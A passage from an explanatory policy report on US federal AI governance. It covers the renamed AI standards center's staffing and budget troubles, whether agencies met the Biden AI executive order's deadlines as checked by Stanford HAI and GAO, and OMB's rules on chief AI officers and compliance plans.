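In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety," but much of its work stayed the same. According to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), Lutnick told CAISI to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and to make voluntary agreements with developers. He also wanted it to evaluate foreign adversaries' AI systems and help ensure that the US dominates international AI standards.

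Trump's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommended that CAISI also lead the evaluation of national security risks from frontier models, help agencies respond to AI incidents, and support research on how models work and how people can keep control of them. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's companion, which NIST had finished a year earlier, lists misinformation as one of its 12 risks, so NIST would have to revise that document too for the two to be consistent.

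Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reports that the AI Action Plan gives CAISI 17 tasks. NIST's own summary of Biden's order listed nine for the whole agency. The two lists may divide the work differently, but CAISI's job was clearly no smaller. CAISI was trying to recruit engineers, biologists and security experts through federal hiring, guest research posts and nonprofit partners.

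### Staff and money in 2026

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The four senators had requested the same amount two years earlier, when the institute was just starting. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. The authorization would only set a limit, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

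The center has also had trouble keeping leaders. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. By then, Trump's June order had also given NIST a part in setting up the government's classified test of frontier models.

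That autumn the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence." ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the center as "tiny" and says it has lost staff. Its budget is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center to report to it informally. Critics fear this could let politics or industry interests influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

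With so little money, the center relies partly on companies. In October, Scale AI, which sells AI testing services, released 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. The questions measure how much a model helps a novice with work that could be useful or harmful. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government had chosen the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The arrangement gives the center a test it might not have been able to afford, but makes part of the government's testing depend on a private supplier.

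The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The halt was either incomplete or temporary, because NIST's list of recent publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August. After that release, members of Congress were already asking about the missing reports. On November 24 the center published draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The center is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

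## Whether agencies met their deadlines

In the order's first year, the White House announced five times that agencies had met every deadline so far. Outside researchers could confirm only some of these claims, often because agencies had published too little to check. Few missed deadlines can be documented, but one agency finished a task five months late, and the White House counted at least one other task as complete while describing it as still in progress.

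### The 90-day story

Nextgov/FCW's story on the first announcement is still available from Government Executive as *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says*. The White House issued its statement on Monday, January 29, 2024, the day after the 90-day deadline. The story's list of finished tasks includes the reporting duty for AI developers, the proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers, and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. Ahead of schedule, the National Science Foundation funded new regional research programs, OMB asked for public comments on AI and privacy, and the Energy Department set up an office to coordinate its AI work.

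The story relies heavily on the White House's statement, sometimes nearly word for word. The White House wrote that agencies "reported" completing their tasks, but the reporter wrote that "The White House confirmed it has met all of the 90-day benchmarks," which sounds as if someone had checked. The headline more carefully attributes the claim to the White House. Nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure sectors they oversee, such as transportation and finance, but the reporter wrote that they had assessed the risks of "their uses of AI systems."

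Nextgov/FCW quoted two outsiders. Marci Harris, who runs the POPVOX Foundation, praised the executive branch for responding quickly to a changing technology. Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, an advocacy group against AI bias, pointed out that existing laws already apply to AI. Neither commented on whether agencies had finished particular tasks, so the White House was readers' only source on that question.

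About a third of the tasks on the White House's list also had no bearing on whether agencies had met the 90-day deadline. MeriTalk counted nearly 30 completed tasks on the list, of which three were finished early and seven had no specific deadline.

### The later announcements

On March 28, the White House announced that agencies had completed all the 150-day tasks, including OMB's rules for agencies' own use of AI. On April 29, it said agencies had also completed all the 180-day tasks, and had done so "on schedule." The 180-day tasks included safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies had also hired more than 150 people for AI work since the signing.

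The White House made its 270-day announcement on July 26, 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*. According to MeriTalk, nearly a dozen agencies reported finishing 17 tasks, and the departments of Education and Veterans Affairs each completed a task more than three months early. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* led with Apple's voluntary safety pledge and noted that some details of the agencies' work were not immediately public.

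The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), released on October 30, 2024, made the broadest claim, that agencies had completed every task due in the first year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all." It also said they had hired over 250 AI specialists. The four earlier announcements had all said that agencies "reported" finishing their work, but this one stated it as fact.

### Stanford's line-by-line check

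Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided the order into 150 requirements and searched for public evidence on each. They marked a requirement as implemented only if they found evidence besides the White House's statement, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting. They used "in progress" for tasks an agency had partly done and for tasks that require continuing work.

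Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) gave the first results on whether agencies met their deadlines, using evidence available by February 8. Of the 21 requirements due within 90 days, it confirmed 11 as fully implemented, rated eight as in progress and could not verify two. It described this as a 90% success rate, which counts the eight unfinished or ambiguous tasks as successes. A later Stanford HAI page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, reported the same results as 52% confirmed. The lower figure is the better test of the White House's claim that the tasks were complete.

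Agencies may have finished or made progress on some of the other 48%. Homeland Security did not publish the critical infrastructure assessments, probably because attackers could use them to choose targets, so the researchers rated that task as in progress even though all nine agencies may have filed on time. The State Department had widened the group of visa applicants who could skip an interview, but the order also required it to keep enough visa appointments available, which is an ongoing task.

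Other gaps are harder to excuse. The White House said the Transportation Department had set up an AI working group, but the researchers found no specific information about it elsewhere. Publishing a notice about the group would have posed little risk to national security.

By the 180-day mark, the researchers could confirm that agencies had met 49 of 69 requirements, or 71%. They last updated their tracker in June 2024, so it cannot be used to check the 270-day and one-year claims.

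### The GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed internal documents and interviewed officials for *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on September 9. From the order's more than 100 requirements, GAO selected 13 that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. All 13 concerned managing the government's use of AI, hiring people to work on it or coordinating the order. GAO rated every one "fully implemented" as of June 2024.

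Some of these requirements took very little work. The White House AI Council existed as soon as Biden signed the order, because the order created it. Another requirement told the board of a federal technology fund to "consider" giving AI projects priority, and officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023. GAO also gave OMB full credit for its instructions on listing agencies' AI uses, although OMB had issued the instructions then in force in early 2023, months before the order, and its update was still a draft.

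Three days after the audit came out, Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said at a summit hosted by Nextgov/FCW that the good result "makes sense" because one would expect the "low-hanging fruit" to come early, MeriTalk reported. His colleague Dave Hinchman had said the week before that 150 days was not long for such a large government, and that agencies were using less AI than people thought.

Government Executive ran Nextgov/FCW's story on the audit under the headline *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says*. "All" is wrong because, for example, the Office of Personnel Management's guidance on generative AI for federal workers was due in April 2024, after GAO's cutoff. The text of the story is more accurate. It refers to 13 "initial" benchmarks, but leaves out that the order contained more than 100 requirements and that GAO had picked ones with clear deliverables.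 A reader could easily think GAO had checked most of the order, when it had checked about one-eighth.

### Deadlines that agencies missed or may have missed

The table below lists the main recorded problems with the order's tasks that had deadlines. "Late" means the agency finished after the due date, and "incomplete" means it had not finished by then. "Unverifiable" means only that Stanford's researchers found no public evidence by May 31, 2024.

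| Task | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for faster security approval of AI cloud services | January 2024 | Late: issued June 27, 2024 |
| Defense Department pilot of AI for finding software flaws | April 27, 2024 | Incomplete: "made progress" by April 29 |
| NIST guidelines on misuse of dual-use foundation models | July 26, 2024 | Incomplete: first draft issued that day |
| NIST guidelines on differential privacy | October 29, 2024 | Incomplete: still a draft in January 2025 |
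| Two State Department reviews of rules for exchange visitors | February 27, 2024 | Unverifiable |
| Three State and Homeland Security tasks on attracting foreign AI talent | April 27, 2024 | Unverifiable |

The clearest missed deadline was for the General Services Administration's framework for prioritizing AI tools in FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. GAO's favorable audit shows that the framework was issued five months after it was due. GAO still rated the requirement as fully implemented because it was checking whether agencies had done the work, not whether they had done it on time. The White House had announced in January that every 90-day task was complete. It may have been counting a draft, since GAO wrote that the agency "finalized and issued" the framework in June.

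Nextgov/FCW and FedScoop both missed that the audit contradicts the White House's January claim. Nextgov/FCW repeated the claim at the end of its story on the audit. FedScoop went further and reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements "by the March 2024 deadline."

The White House contradicted itself in its April announcement about the Defense Department's pilot, which the order told the department to "complete" within 180 days. It claimed that agencies had finished all the 180-day tasks, but also said that Defense had "made progress" on the pilot. In late May, an Army spokesperson named the tool that the department had chosen for the pilot, according to Stanford HAI's tracker. The one-year announcement lists the pilot among the work agencies had done, so Defense probably finished it during the summer or fall.

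Whether the NIST drafts count as missed deadlines depends on how strictly one reads the order. A published draft is useful to developers, but the order asked for guidelines, and a draft can still change.

The immigration tasks are the weakest evidence of missed deadlines. The order only told the State Department to "consider" new criteria for its Exchange Visitor Skills List, which helps determine which visitors must return home for two years after their stay. The department could have considered new criteria, decided against them and had nothing to publish. Homeland Security had to review the immigration routes open to AI experts. The one-year announcement says agencies clarified two types of work visa, so some of this work may have appeared after the tracker's last update.

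These cases are a small share of the more than 100 tasks. They disprove the White House's claim of a perfect record, but they don't show that agencies neglected the order.

### OMB's rules for agencies' own use of AI

Writing OMB's rules was one of the order's most important tasks, and OMB finished them on the day they were due. But the rules were overdue under a 2020 law, in which Congress had required guidance on how agencies buy and use AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published six weeks after Biden signed the order, found that the government still had no such guidance.

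Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2023, in a story carried by Washington Technology, that OMB's draft would require agencies to first identify any AI that affected people's rights or safety, such as a system that helps decide who gets government benefits. Before relying on such a system, they would have to assess its likely effects, test it in real-world conditions and get an independent evaluation. They would also have to keep monitoring it, tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a remedy such as an appeal. An agency that could not meet these requirements by August 1, 2024 would have to stop using the system or get a waiver.

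OMB's Jason Miller told Nextgov/FCW that the government already had more than 700 uses of AI. GAO counted about 1,200 the following month. GAO's figure includes planned uses, and it found that some agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate, so neither number is very reliable. The incomplete inventories were a problem for the new rules, because an agency can't apply safeguards to a system it has not listed.

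The final memo, M-24-10, moved the date for the safeguards from August to December 1, giving agencies eight months from the memo's publication instead of four. The order had not set a date for the safeguards, so this was not a missed deadline, but the delay was a political disadvantage. It moved the date from three months before the election to after it, only 50 days before Trump took office.

The White House said the safeguards would, for example, let air travelers refuse facial recognition without losing their place in line and have a person oversee AI that supported critical diagnoses in federal health care. An agency's leaders could keep a system that failed the requirements if they justified the decision, for instance by explaining that dropping it would seriously disrupt critical work.

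GAO's audit and Stanford's later research both ended before December 1, so neither shows how many agencies had the safeguards in place by then. This is a serious gap because the safeguards would have affected the public more directly than anything else in the memo.

### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

More is known about the memo's earlier deadlines. By May 27, 2024, each agency had to name a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. By September 24, each agency had to publish a plan for complying with the memo or declare that it did not use the kinds of AI the memo covered.

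Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the websites of 266 agencies for evidence of both, using information public by October 20, 2024. They also interviewed some chief AI officers anonymously. Only 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30%, had publicly named an officer, but many of the 266 are bureaus inside larger departments. Among parent agencies alone, the share was 76%. All 24 of the government's major agencies had named an officer, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Some of the rest may have reported an officer to OMB without announcing it publicly.

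The results for compliance plans were more mixed.

| | On time | Late, but published by October 20 | Not published by October 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 major agencies | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| 11 other large agencies | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Thirteen of these 35 agencies therefore missed the September deadline. There were far fewer documented problems with the order's own tasks. OMB's memo set this deadline, so the misses do not directly contradict the White House's claim about actions in the order. But they suggest that agencies were better at tasks assigned to one office than at requirements that applied to all of them. By comparison, only five of 40 agencies had published the plans required under a 2019 order from Trump's first term.

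Agencies also found it harder to carry out their plans than to publish them. Of the 42 agencies with plans, 25 reported having internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they put safeguards into practice. Two-thirds reported barriers to using AI responsibly, most commonly a lack of money, expertise and technical infrastructure. Agencies outside the Defense Department that asked Congress to fund their chief AI officers' work requested an average of $270,000, enough for perhaps one or two employees.

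Nextgov/FCW interviewed several of these officers for a series collected in Government Executive's *The Rise of the Chief AI Officer*, beginning with those at the Transportation Security Administration and the departments of Energy and Labor. According to the introduction, some agencies gave the job to an official who already had another one, while others made it a separate position. The introduction gives no numbers, but Wang and colleagues found that 71 of the 80 officers, or 89%, had another job, most often as chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had hired someone from outside government.

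Officers at small agencies told the researchers that combining the jobs made sense because there was too little AI work for a full-time position. Some at larger agencies saw advantages in a dedicated officer, since questions from Congress and the press could take up much of the officer's time. The researchers warned that short deadlines and a focus on risk paperwork could lead to "compliance theater," in which agencies follow the rules on paper without anyone taking charge of how they use AI. They noted that they had not measured whether compliance did any good.

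In April 2025, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which kept chief AI officers, compliance plans and yearly inventories. It also kept required safeguards, but combined Biden's separate categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI." Agencies had a year to apply these safeguards, which moved the deadline to April 2026, 16 months later than in Biden's memo.
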